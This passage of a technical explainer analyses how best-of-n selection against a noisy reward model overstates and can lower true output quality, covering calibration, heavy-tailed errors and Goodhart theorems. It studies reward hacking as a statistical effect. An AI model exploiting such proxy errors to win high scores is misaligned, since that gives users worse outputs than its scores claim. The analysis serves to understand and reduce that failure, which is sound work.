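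The unbiased and calibrated scores rank the outputs identically, so best-of-n returns the same outputs with either. With n = 2, the chosen output's true quality averages 5.375. Its calibrated score also averages 5.375, while its unbiased score averages 5.75, an overstatement of 0.375. Noise still does harm in the calibrated case, because a perfect judge would have chosen better outputs, but the calibrated score already includes that loss.

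Aouad and colleagues use posterior means as the scores in one of their proofs, so the scores don't overstate true quality on average. A larger KL budget never lowers the highest achievable average score, so in their model true quality can level off as the budget grows but cannot fall.

With plenty of comparisons, the usual training loss favours calibrated scores. The loss is lowest when the predicted preference probabilities match how often people prefer each output, so a reward model that cannot tell two kinds of output apart minimises the loss by scoring them alike. With few comparisons, the loss can favour miscalibrated scores. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) considers three options with true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons between the first and second options, but only one between the first and third. The third option wins that comparison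 with probability 27%. If it does, the loss keeps falling as the third option's score rises, so training to convergence gives it an infinite score, and anyone who selects by score picks an option whose true score is 0.

Zhu and colleagues note that developers usually train a reward model for only one pass through the data, because its predictions on new comparisons can get worse after that. Stopping early keeps the scores finite. A trained reward model is therefore probably close to calibrated on the kinds of output that appear in many training comparisons and much less reliable on the rest, so neither textbook case describes it exactly.

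Rescaling makes the overstatement in the founding experiment even harder to interpret. The labels recorded which output the gold model preferred but not how strongly, so the raw proxy scores had the wrong scale. After training, Gao and colleagues multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant, chosen to best match its predicted preferences to the gold model's probabilities on a validation set. A noisier proxy would tend to get a smaller constant, which is a form of shrinkage. If this had calibrated the scores perfectly, the proxy and gold curves would have coincided, leaving no gap to attribute to regressional Goodhart.

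A single constant cannot do that for every prompt and every score level. The remaining gap may therefore come partly from poor calibration among the highest scores, which is closer to the extremal explanation than to the classic curse. The rescaling doesn't affect the fall in true quality under best-of-n, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

Calibration on ordinary data does little to guarantee that a model is accurate about the option an optimiser selects. Bastani and colleagues construct a model of treatment effects that is accurate, stable and calibrated on historical data from randomly assigned treatments. Yet the treatment with the best prediction has no benefit, and the model can overstate its effect by an arbitrarily large amount. The data covered the whole range of treatments, but the optimiser chose one at the very end.

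Best-of-n is a milder case, since every candidate comes from the original language model. If the scores were calibrated at every level for each prompt, selection would cause no overstatement for any n. But Gao and colleagues held back 10,000 comparisons spread over many prompts, and these would contain hardly any outputs that score as high for their prompt as the best of 60,000 draws. A reward model can pass a check on such data and still be badly wrong about the outputs selected at large n.

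### Later measurements

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, apply the term "winner's curse" to the fall in true quality as well as to the overstatement. They list four ways true quality can respond as n grows: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their theorem, which allows at most one turning point for any bounded measure of true quality, is too strong. Suppose quality is 1 for outputs between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles of score and for the top 0.001%, and 0 for all others. Average quality is then 0.95 for best-of-50, 0.06 for best-of-5,000 and 1.00 for best-of-1,000,000. Gui and colleagues prove a version that allows for this, in which true quality changes direction as n grows at most as many times as average quality does as the score rises. Whether there is a single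 peak therefore needs to be checked in each case.

Aouad and colleagues ran the closest replication of the original experiment, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and tested best-of-n up to n = 8,192 on 128 new prompts. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how their coefficients depend on the amount of data. In the replication, each proxy's peak gold score grew roughly as √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. When the labels were noisy, log M fit slightly better than √(log M). These results support a peak that rises slowly with more data, but they do not test the −βd² term. They also rely on a gold model, and the team leaves tests with human preferences to future work.

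Problems with checkable answers don't require a gold model, and the fall is less common on them. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with up to 32 answers per prompt. Only one of the 65 combinations showed a statistically clear rise and then fall. With Eurus-RM-7B on a programming test, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had dropped 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three other reward models, accuracy on the same test fell from the first extra draw, with losses of between 7.6 and 17.1 points. The team found no such failures in mathematics, science questions, general knowledge or instruction-following.

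In a separate test with 256 answers per problem, they found no clear fall in accuracy when four reward models were given both the question and the answer. When one of the four was given only the answers on a mathematics test, its accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 points lower at n = 256. Hiding the question while keeping the usual chat format did not reproduce this fall, so the unfamiliar format may have been part of the cause.

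These tests cover a much smaller range than the original. Best-of-32 corresponds to 2.5 nats and best-of-60,000 to 10 nats, so a curve that is still rising at n = 32 may fall later. Yano and colleagues tested larger values of n, using six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Accuracy rose slowly in some settings, levelled off in some, and fell in others. It fell especially often with the reward model RAMO-Llama3.1-8B.

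Results for image generation are similar at small n. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a vision-language model picks the best of n images for each of 398 prompts. Average accuracy was still rising at n = 32, and on the hard prompts it rose until about n = 120 and then stayed flat. The exception was a group of prompts about new objects, where accuracy peaked at n = 20 and was 0.6 points lower at n = 32. None of these studies of answers and images measures the overstatement, because a reward model's score and a percentage of correct answers are not on the same scale.

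Human ratings are available only for much gentler optimisation. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, took summaries, translations and stories that several people had already rated, and gave more weight to the items with higher proxy scores. They prove that for small KL the gain in human rating is approximately

A√KL + B × KL.

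This is the best-of-n law, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. The derivation needs only mild conditions on how scores and ratings vary together, so almost any proxy will follow the formula at small KL. A good fit there is therefore no evidence for a particular mechanism. The original result is notable because the formula still worked at 10 nats, where this derivation gives no reason to expect it.

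The value of B is more informative, because it is exactly zero when scores and ratings are jointly Gaussian. Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the others. Including B reduced the average prediction error by 34% for summaries, 26% for translations and 6% for stories, though the improvement for stories was not statistically clear. Human ratings therefore differ from the Gaussian prediction even under gentle selection, although B contributed only a small part of the predicted gain. The tests stop at a KL of 0.10, about half that of best-of-2, and the team does not take a negative B to predict that quality will eventually fall.

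## How skew and rare large errors change the overstatement

When a reward model's errors are Gaussian, their standard deviation determines how much it overstates the chosen output. With other distributions, two reward models whose errors have the same standard deviation can overstate the chosen output by very different amounts. This is easiest to see when all n outputs are equally good. Selection then picks the output with the largest error, so the overstatement is the average of the largest of n errors, and the choice doesn't affect true quality.

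### How fast the largest error grows

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest of many draws. One of its facts holds for every continuous distribution. Take the largest of n independent errors, work out the probability p that a fresh error would exceed it, and record −log p. *Information-theoretic convergence of extreme values to the Gumbel distribution* (2020) proves that −log p averages the harmonic number

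H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

which is about log n + 0.577. This corresponds to a p of about 0.56/n. So the largest of 1,000 errors typically lies near the level that one error in 1,800 exceeds, whatever the distribution.

The size of an error at that level depends on the tail. To find the growth rate, we set the tail probability P(X > t) equal to 1/n and solve for t. For a Gaussian tail, which shrinks roughly as e^(−t²/2), this gives the √(2 log n) rate mentioned earlier. An exponential tail, e^(−t), gives log n, and a power-law tail, 1/t^a, gives n^(1/a). Multiplying n by 1,000 adds about 6.9 to the largest error under the exponential tail, but makes it about ten times as large under a power law with a = 3.

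The average of the largest of n standard normal draws grows like √(2 log n), but that expression is a poor estimate of it. For n = 500, DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, put the average at 3.04, whereas √(2 log n) is 3.53. They recommend dropping the approximation unless n is enormous. Using the level that a standard normal draw exceeds with probability 0.56/n, they get 3.06 for n = 500.

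Yano and colleagues explain that the largest of n draws, suitably rescaled, can approach only three kinds of distribution as n grows. It approaches a Gumbel distribution if the tail is Gaussian or exponential, a Fréchet if the tail follows a power law, and usually a Weibull if the draws have a fixed upper limit. If errors have such a limit, the overstatement cannot exceed it.

### Four error distributions with the same variance

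In the following table, every error distribution has mean zero and variance 1, and the entries are overstatements in standard deviations.

| Error distribution | n = 2 | n = 8 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.56 | 1.42 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| Exponential, right-skewed | 0.50 | 1.72 | 4.19 | 6.49 |
| Exponential, left-skewed | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Pareto with a = 3 | 0.35 | 1.44 | 5.53 | 13.9 |

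The Gaussian row is k(n) from the earlier Gaussian formula. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists k(n) up to n = 200 and compares methods for larger n.

The right-skewed exponential row can be derived from n independent exponential waiting times that start together and each average 1. The shortest averages 1/n. That leaves n − 1 still running, and because an exponential waiting time has no memory, the next one ends after a further 1/(n − 1) on average. The longest therefore averages 1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1 = H(n). *On cumulative entropies in terms of moments of order statistics* (Balakrishnan, Buono and Longobardi, 2020) uses the same value. The standard deviation is already 1, so we only need to subtract the mean, which leaves H(n) − 1.

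The left-skewed row reverses the sign, so each error is 1 minus a waiting time. The largest error comes from the shortest wait and averages 1 − 1/n.

The Pareto row uses a quantity Y that exceeds y with probability 1/y³, for y of at least 1. Y has mean 1.5 and variance 0.75, so we rescale it by subtracting 1.5 and dividing by the standard deviation, 0.866. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the average of the largest of n such draws, before rescaling, as n × B(n, 2/3), where B is the beta function. This average is 1.5 at n = 1, and going from n − 1 to n draws multiplies it by n/(n − 1/3). At n = 2 it is 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8, or 0.35 after rescaling. At n = 1,000 it is 13.5, or 13.9 after rescaling.

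At n = 1,000, the overstatements of these four reward models range from 1.0 to 13.9, although a developer who measured only the mean squared error would consider the models equally accurate.

The heavy-tailed Pareto errors cause the smallest overstatement at n = 2, but they overtake the Gaussian errors at n = 8 and the right-skewed exponential errors at about n = 23. Variance gives large errors extra weight because it squares them. The highest 1% of the Pareto errors account for 61% of their variance, compared with 7% for the Gaussian errors, so the other Pareto errors have to be small to keep the total variance at 1. Best-of-2 includes one of the top 1% only about 2% of the time and so mostly chooses between small errors, while best-of-1,000 almost always includes several of the top 1%.

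At n = 2, the overstatement also cannot be much larger than in the Gaussian case, whatever the error distribution. *Universal Bounds for Mean Range and Extreme Observation* (Hartley and David, 1954) derived upper limits on the average largest of n draws for a given standard deviation. The general limit, as Balakrishnan and colleagues state it, is (n − 1)/√(2n − 1) standard deviations above the mean. This is 0.58 at n = 2, barely above the Gaussian value of 0.56, but 22.3 at n = 1,000.

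At n = 2, an error distribution and its mirror image produce the same average overstatement. The larger of two errors averages the mean plus half the average gap between them, and reversing the signs does not change the gap. For larger n, the direction of the skew matters a great deal. With left skew, the reward model's scores are sometimes far too low but never too high by more than a standard deviation.

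Reversing the Pareto errors, so that the power-law tail contains only underestimates, also reduces the overstatement. At n = 1,000 it falls from 13.9 to 0.58, well below the Gaussian value. Laplace errors, which have exponential tails on both sides, give 4.80 at the same n, which is between the values in the two exponential rows and above the Gaussian one.

The growth rate alone is a weak guide to the overstatement at moderate n. Errors whose upper tail shrinks as e^(−√t) are heavy-tailed by the usual definition. But *On the Optimality of Perturbations in Stochastic and Adversarial Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2019), which studies algorithms that add random noise to their estimates before choosing, gives a growth rate of only (log n)² for the largest draw, which any power of n eventually overtakes. At variance 1, however, the overstatement from these errors is 5.94 at n = 100, slightly more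 than from the Pareto errors, and 12.4 at n = 1,000, slightly less. The gap becomes large only at much higher n. At n = 1,000,000, the overstatement is 46 for these errors and 155 for the Pareto errors.

### Equal typical error instead of equal variance

Heavy tails have an advantage at small n because every distribution was given the same variance. We could instead match the median absolute error, which is the size, ignoring sign, that half of the errors exceed. It is 0.67 for standard Gaussian errors and 0.40 for the Pareto errors in the table, so matching them means multiplying every Pareto error by 1.67.

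| Error distribution | n = 2 | n = 8 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.56 | 1.42 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| Pareto, same variance | 0.35 | 1.44 | 5.53 | 13.9 |
| Pareto, same median absolute error | 0.58 | 2.40 | 9.23 | 23.2 |

The Pareto errors now cause a larger overstatement at every n in the table. By checking a few dozen outputs, a developer can estimate the typical error reasonably well but can learn little about the variance if most of it comes from errors too rare to appear in the sample. The comparison at equal typical error is less reassuring, but it is more relevant to a developer who has only done such a check.

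If the error follows a power law with an exponent of 2 or less, its variance is infinite and the first comparison is impossible. Exponents this low occur in real data, and *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* estimates one of about 1.3 for the populations of US cities. At exponents of 1 or less, the mean is also infinite, and so is the overstatement.

### When true quality varies

Suppose true quality now varies too, following a standard normal distribution independent of the errors. If the errors are also standard normal, error makes up half of the winning score on average, as derived earlier. With the Pareto errors from the first table, that share rises towards 100% as the number of candidates grows.

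We can show this without a simulation. The chosen output cannot be better than the best of the n outputs, whose quality averages k(n). The winning score is at least the score of the output with the largest error. That output's quality averages zero because error and quality are independent, so its average score equals the overstatement in the first table. At n = 1,000, quality therefore makes up at most 3.24/13.9, or 23%, of the average winning score. At n = 1,000,000, the limit is 4.86/155, or 3%.

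The actual percentages are lower still, because the output with a very large error is usually of ordinary quality. An output could score 20 with a quality of 0 and an error of 20, or with a quality of 3 and an error of 17. Under the Pareto distribution, an error near 17 is less than twice as likely as one near 20, but a quality near 0 is about 90 times as likely as one near 3, so the first combination is much more probable. With Gaussian errors, an error near 17 is about e^55 times as likely as one near 20, so the second combination is far more probable.

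Gui and colleagues consider how much the log-likelihood falls as the error grows large enough to produce an extreme score without high quality. For power-law errors, the decrease per extra point approaches zero as the score rises.

The result reverses if quality has the power-law tail and the errors are Gaussian. The winner is then usually an output of exceptional quality with an ordinary error, and the overstatement shrinks towards zero as n grows. If both have power-law tails with the same exponent and scale, about half of the winning score is error on average, as in the Gaussian case with equal variances. Unlike in the Gaussian case, however, almost all of an individual winner's score at large n comes from either quality or error, each about half the time.

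*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reports a best-of-n simulation with normal and non-normal errors. True quality followed a normal distribution or a Student-t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 2. The errors were normal, log-normal, or Student-t with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom, each with a standard deviation of 1. The simulation also used errors from a Lévy distribution, a power law with a = 1/2 and an infinite mean.

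In the cases with finite variance, error made up only a fifth of the score variance. Under the all-Gaussian formula, it would also make up a fifth of the winning score at every n, but with power-law errors and normal quality, its share climbs towards 100% as n grows. The simulation recorded true quality rather than the overstatement. True quality rose steadily with n when the errors were normal, but never rose significantly above zero when they were Lévy. With a = 1/2, the typical largest error grows as n², so ten times as many draws make it about 100 times as large.

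### Why a few trials can miss it

A developer can measure the overstatement by running best-of-n on some prompts, checking the chosen outputs carefully and averaging the errors. With power-law errors, that average depends heavily on a few prompts that a small test will probably miss.

The outputs are again equally good, and the errors follow a Pareto distribution with a = 1.5. These errors have a finite mean but infinite variance, so we keep their original scale, where the smallest possible draw is 1, and subtract only their mean of 3. At n = 1,000, the average overstatement is 265, but the median is 125, and about 80% of selections overstate by less than the average. The worst 1% of selections account for 24% of the average overstatement.

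A test on 20 prompts has an 82% chance of including none of that worst 1%. In such tests, the measured overstatement is about a quarter too low on average. In a test that includes one, it is about twice the true figure. Two careful developers could therefore get very different figures for the same reward model. If a is 1 or less, testing more prompts does not fix this, because the average has no finite value to approach. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* warns that a sample average from such a distribution is always finite but is not a reliable guide to the next sample.

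Very rare errors can dominate the average overstatement even at small n, because a single error can be as large as the tail allows. Gui and colleagues' bound, under which a rare fault has little effect until n approaches the reciprocal of its frequency, does not rule this out, because it limits the effect on true quality when quality itself is bounded. Suppose that the errors are standard normal, except that one output in 10,000 gets an extra 1,000 points. Best-of-8 then overstates by 1.42 on most prompts and by about 1,000 on one prompt in 1,250, for an average of about 2.2. A test on 100 prompts has a 92% chance of missing the fault and giving an estimate of roughly 1.4.

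### Estimating a mean safely from heavy-tailed data

When each option's estimate is an average of repeated measurements, an analyst can make the estimate more cautious. *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (Van Parys and Zwart, 2026) studies how to do this when the measurements are non-negative and heavy-tailed, such as revenue from a decision. The aim is an estimate that rarely exceeds the true mean but is no lower than necessary.

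An obvious way to avoid overestimating a mean is to subtract a safety margin Δ from the average of m measurements. With light tails, the chance that the result is still too high shrinks exponentially as m grows. With a power-law tail, the chance is approximately m × P(one measurement > Δm), because a single measurement that large can raise the average by more than the margin. For a Pareto distribution with a = 3, this equals 1/(Δ³m²), so ten times as much data makes an overestimate only 100 times less likely.

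Setting the probability in the same formula to 1/n and solving for Δ gives n^(1/3)/m^(2/3). When n is very large, averaging eight measurements of every option (m = 8) therefore cuts the overstatement from the optimizer's curse to about a quarter, but the overstatement still grows as the cube root of n.

Van Parys and Zwart compare several alternatives. Capping very large measurements before averaging works, but the analyst has to know a bound on a quantity such as the mean square, which is hard to learn from heavy-tailed data. Subtracting a multiple of the sample standard deviation from the average requires no such bound, but a huge measurement raises the deduction by more than it raises the average, so the estimate can end up far too low.

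The method they favour considers every distribution on the non-negative numbers that is close to the data, in the sense that the KL divergence of the data from it is at most r nats. The estimate is the lowest mean among those distributions. If r = λ/m with λ above 1, they prove that the chance of overestimating the mean is at most

(eλ log m + e²) e^(−λ),

whatever the distribution. With 1,000 measurements and λ = 10, this is 0.9%. They also prove that for power-law data, no method with the same guarantee can be systematically less cautious, apart from a small adjustment to r.

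The guarantee covers one option at a time, but the optimizer's curse comes from choosing among many. Adding up each option's probability of being overestimated gives an upper limit on the chance that the method overestimates any of them. With 100 options and λ = 15, that limit is 0.9%, so the chosen option's estimate is almost certainly not too high.

The extra caution need not lower the estimate much. Their example uses the Pareto distribution from the table above, before centring. With a radius of r = 0.011, the estimate falls by about 0.096 in the long run, when the true mean is 1.5.

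The method relies on independent measurements of each option that average to its true value. Scoring an output repeatedly with the same reward model does not provide them, because the score rarely changes.

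## How the error's tail changes the true quality of the chosen output

The chosen output may still be good even if the reward model badly overstates its quality. A very high score can come from high quality, a large positive error, or some of each, and the tail of the error distribution determines which is most likely. Suppose the error is independent of true quality, so good and bad outputs have the same error distribution.

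### One score, two explanations

In the simplest case, an output is either bad, with a true quality of 0, or good, with a true quality of 1, and the two kinds are equally common. An output with score u is then either a good one with an error of u − 1 or a bad one with an error of u. If f is the density of the errors, Bayes' rule gives

P(V = 1 | U = u) = f(u − 1) / (f(u − 1) + f(u)).

The answer depends only on how much more common an error of u − 1 is than an error of u. The table below uses Gaussian errors with standard deviation 1, Laplace errors with density proportional to e^(−|x|), and Student-t errors with 3 degrees of freedom.

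| Chance that the output is good | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 10 | Score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian error | 0.62 | 0.82 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| Laplace error | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Student-t error | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

With Gaussian errors, the odds that the output is good are e^(u − 1/2), so each extra point of score multiplies them by 2.7. With Laplace errors, the odds are e to 1 at every score from 1 upwards, so a higher score adds no information. With Student-t errors, the odds rise to about 3 to 1 at a score of 2.3 and then fall back towards even. At a score of 100, the output is only slightly more likely to be good than bad, because an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99.

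Drawing more outputs pushes the winning score up, so best-of-n inherits these patterns.

| Chance that best-of-n returns a good output | n = 2 | n = 11 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian error | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Laplace error | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Student-t error | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The overstatement grows without limit in all three rows, because the winning score keeps rising and true quality cannot exceed 1, but only the Student-t row shows over-optimisation. With Gaussian errors and n = 10,000, the winner scores about 4.7 on average, about 3.7 more than its true quality, yet 98% of winners are good.

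Gui and colleagues calculated the best n for this two-value case under several Student-t errors. It is 5 with 1 degree of freedom, 11 with 3, and between 22 and 24 with 5. These figures hardly change when the errors are three times as large. The size of the errors mainly affects the true quality of the chosen output at the best n.

### The general result for bounded quality

The same reasoning applies to any true quality with an upper and a lower limit. Let ψ(x) be the rate at which −log f(x) rises at an error of x, in nats per point. If a high-quality output and a low-quality one have the same score, the low-quality one must have a larger error, and ψ measures how quickly the log density falls between the two errors.

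Gui and colleagues prove that if ψ(x) approaches a limit λ for large errors, the average true quality of outputs with a given score approaches

E[V e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)]

as the score rises. This is the average quality of the original outputs after each receives a weight of e^(λV). Best-of-n approaches the same value as n grows.

For Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ, ψ(x) is x/σ², which grows without limit. The weights then favour the best outputs so strongly that the average quality approaches the highest available. For Laplace errors with density proportional to e^(−|x|/b), λ is 1/b, and the average quality levels off between the unselected average and the maximum. In the two-value case, it levels off at 88% for b = 1/2, 73% for b = 1 and 62% for b = 2. For Student-t, Pareto and log-normal errors, λ is zero, so every output gets the same weight and the average quality returns to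 that of an unselected output.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) gave an earlier version of this result in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They studied outputs whose scores exceed a threshold, with true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the errors are exponential and average 0.1, their formula puts the plateau in average quality at 0.90, reached once the threshold keeps only the top 10% of scores. With power-law errors, average quality rose and then fell back to its value without selection. With log-normal errors, their numerical calculations suggested that it rose, fell and then rose again to a higher level, although they warn that these calculations may be unreliable. Since log-normal errors have λ = 0, any second rise must be temporary.

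Heavy-tailed errors can eliminate the whole benefit of selection, but if they are independent of true quality, they cannot make the chosen output worse than a random one on average. An output with higher true quality is at least as likely to beat any given set of competing scores, because its error comes from the same distribution. In the five-output example at the start, the chosen output had lower true quality than a random one only because the errors depended on quality, with the reward model underrating the two best outputs and no others. If bad outputs have wider errors than good ones, the bad outputs can dominate even with Gaussian scores, as Yano and colleagues show for incorrect answers.

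### Light tails do not prevent a temporary fall

The limit λ determines where quality ends up as n grows, but quality can fall and recover on the way. Gui and colleagues show that if ψ never decreases, true quality never falls as n grows, whatever the distribution of quality. Such error distributions are called log-concave and include the Gaussian, Laplace and logistic. For every other smooth error distribution, there is a two-valued distribution of quality for which a higher score means lower average quality over some range of scores.

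For example, let 99% of the errors in the two-value case be Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the other 1% Gaussian with standard deviation 10. Best-of-20 returns a good output about 85% of the time, but best-of-1,000 does so only about 55% of the time. At n = 1,000, about ten outputs have the wider errors, and one of them usually wins. Its error is typically so large that a one-point difference in quality hardly matters. Because the tail is light, best-of-n would still approach perfect selection for a large enough n. But the winning score would have to reach about 174, or 17 of the wider standard deviations, to bring the chance of a good output back to 85%, and no feasible n would produce a score that high.

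A developer could therefore see a lasting fall in quality from errors that are technically light-tailed. Over any practical range of n, quality depends more on the shape of the error distribution at the scores selection reaches than on how its tail behaves in the limit.

### Best-of-n depends only on ranks

The formula behind these results uses ranks instead of scores. As before, let q be an output's rank by score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let Q(q) be the average true quality of outputs at that rank. The average true quality of the best-of-n output is

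∫ Q(q) n q^(n−1) dq, with q running from 0 to 1.

Khalaf and colleagues had already derived this form, as Gui and colleagues acknowledge. The form is a weighted average of quality over ranks, and n affects only the weights. The ranks between a and b have a total weight of bⁿ − aⁿ. At n = 1,000, the top 0.1% of outputs have 63% of the weight, the rest of the top 1% have 37%, and everything below has almost none.

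The formula also gives the value of one more draw. A new output changes the result only if it scores higher than the current winner. The chance that the current winner ranks below a given q and the new output ranks above it is qⁿ(1 − q), which is largest at q = n/(n + 1). Whether the 101st draw helps or harms therefore depends mainly on whether quality rises or falls with rank around the 99th percentile. In the Student-t example, quality peaks at a score of 2.3, which about 10% of outputs exceed, which is why the best n is close to 10.

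Best-of-n uses only the ranks of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves their order leaves the choice unchanged, though it can change the overstatement by any amount. If a developer passes the Student-t scores through σ, the function from the Bradley–Terry model, it compresses them into the range from 0 to 1. Every error then lies between −1 and 1, so the overstatement cannot exceed 1. But best-of-n still returns the same outputs, and the chance of a good one still falls from 73% at n = 11 to 54% at n = 10,000.

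This is consistent with the theorem because compression destroys the independence between error and quality that the theorem requires. On the new scale, the error is always negative for good outputs and positive for bad ones. Whether the error is heavy-tailed or light-tailed therefore predicts true quality only on a scale where error and quality are independent, and such a scale may not exist. When quality has just two values, comparing the ratio of good to bad outputs among the highest scores avoids this problem, since rescaling does not affect that ratio.

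The tail of the scores is less informative than the tail of the error, because a long upper tail of scores may come from errors or from a few excellent outputs, and the scores alone cannot separate the two. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) proposes a selection method that becomes more cautious when the scores for a prompt are heavy-tailed. The method puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and treats the tail as heavy when many outputs score close to the maximum. An order-preserving rescaling can change that measurement without changing which output best-of-n returns. The scale does matter for the proposed method, which also uses the sizes of the scores to weight the candidates.

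### Simulations up to n = 512

Gui and colleagues tested how much of what this theory predicts appears at practical values of n. They simulated all 162 combinations of three distributions of true quality, nine kinds of error and six correlations between score and quality, from 0.5 to 0.95. Each simulation used 20,000 sets of 512 outputs. They counted a downturn only if true quality at n = 512 was clearly below an earlier peak, after allowing for random variation.

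In the main set of 54 combinations, true quality was uniform with a standard deviation of 1. Student-t errors with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom produced a downturn in the chosen output's true quality at all six correlations. Gaussian and Laplace errors never did, although quality mostly levelled off under Laplace errors. Student-t errors with 10 degrees of freedom were borderline. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality rose all the way to n = 512, although by the theorem it must eventually return to the unselected average.

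For Student-t errors with ν degrees of freedom, the benefit of selection eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/ν), so it shrinks more slowly when ν is larger. At n = 512, this factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but 0.81 for ν = 30. Errors with 30 degrees of freedom are heavy-tailed by definition, yet over this range of n they behave much like Gaussian errors.

A more accurate reward model delayed the fall in quality and made it smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak in quality from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the later fall from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak came at n = 128 and the fall was 0.02. A high correlation is therefore evidence against a fall at small n, but it does not rule one out at larger n.

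The distribution of true quality also mattered, with 28 downturns in 54 combinations when quality had two values and 17 when it was Gaussian. These simulations check the theory at finite n, using errors that mostly satisfy its assumptions, and provide no evidence about the errors of real reward models.

Testing a real reward model up to some n cannot establish how it behaves at larger n, because rare faults have little effect when n is small. If one output in 100,000 gets a power-law error and the rest get Gaussian ones, best-of-100 performs almost as if every error were Gaussian. For large enough n, however, the chosen output nearly always has a power-law error, and its true quality is on average no better than that of an unselected output.

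### When true quality has no upper limit

If quality is unbounded, there is no best output to approach, and the tail of quality matters as well as the tail of the error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* has two theorems for this case. Both assume that error and quality are independent and use a simpler form of selection, which accepts a random output from those scoring above a threshold t.

The theorem for light tails requires P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) to approach zero as t grows, which is true of Gaussian errors. If true quality has a finite mean and no upper limit, the average quality of the accepted outputs then grows without limit as t rises. To see why, pick any level c. An output with quality below c needs an error above t − c to be accepted, while one with quality above c + 1 needs at most an error above t − c − 1. The number of accepted outputs below c, relative to those above c + 1, is therefore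 at most

[P(X > t − c) / P(X > t − c − 1)] × [P(V < c) / P(V > c + 1)].

The first factor approaches zero, so outputs below c become a negligible share of those accepted, however high c is.

As selection gets stricter, score and quality can become almost uncorrelated among the accepted outputs even while quality keeps rising. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this the "benign" form of the law. If quality and error are both standard normal, the paper's correlation formula can be checked by direct calculation. Score and quality then have a correlation of 0.71 across all outputs but only about 0.25 within the top 0.1% of scores, yet the average quality of those top outputs is still 2.4 standard deviations above the overall average. So if a developer finds that scores barely predict quality among the top candidates, that doesn't show that selecting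 them was useless.

Laplace errors do not meet the condition, because the ratio P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) settles at a positive constant as t grows. If their density is proportional to e^(−|x|) and quality is standard normal, the weighting formula from the bounded case still applies, and average quality levels off at 1. Laplace errors can therefore limit the benefit of selection even when much better outputs exist.

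The theorem for heavy tails has the opposite conclusion: as the threshold rises, the average quality of accepted outputs returns to E[V], the average without selection. It needs three conditions besides independence:

- True quality has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, meaning that P(X₁ + X₂ > t)/P(X > t) approaches 2 for two independent errors X₁ and X₂. Roughly, a very large sum almost always comes from one very large error rather than two moderately large ones. Power-law and log-normal errors qualify.
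- The tail of quality is sufficiently lighter than the tail of the error. For some p > 1, t^p × P(V > t)/P(X > t) approaches zero.

The proof splits the accepted outputs into four groups by their quality. Outputs of extremely low quality are too rare to affect the average. Outputs that combine high quality with a large error are also rare because the error is subexponential, and the third condition makes outputs accepted on quality alone rare. The remaining outputs have ordinary quality and very large errors. The error's tail is so flat that far out that a small difference in quality hardly changes the chance of acceptance, so these outputs have nearly the same distribution of quality as outputs before selection.

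### When true quality is heavy-tailed too

Heavy-tailed error makes selection fail only when the third condition also holds. If quality is bounded or Gaussian, the condition holds for any power-law error. If quality also follows a power law, the result depends on how the two tails compare.

If P(V > t) is 1/t^a and P(X > t) is 1/t^b, the condition requires a to exceed b by more than 1, so a slightly lighter tail for quality is not enough. With b = 3 and a = 3.5, most accepted outputs at a high threshold pass because of their errors, but the few that pass on quality are so good that they raise the average. When the threshold rises from 100 to 10,000, the share of accepted outputs that pass on quality falls from about 9% to 1%, but average quality rises from about 14 to about 140, compared with 1.4 for an unselected output. Someone who collects thousands of outputs would therefore benefit greatly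 from the selection, although a user who receives only one would usually get an ordinary output.

If quality has the heavier tail by more than the same margin, the theorem applies with quality and error swapped, as in the earlier case of power-law quality with Gaussian errors. Heavy-tailed errors are therefore least harmful when a few outputs are worth vastly more than the rest, as may be true of research ideas. They are most harmful when the best outputs are only modestly better than average, or when an answer can only be right or wrong.

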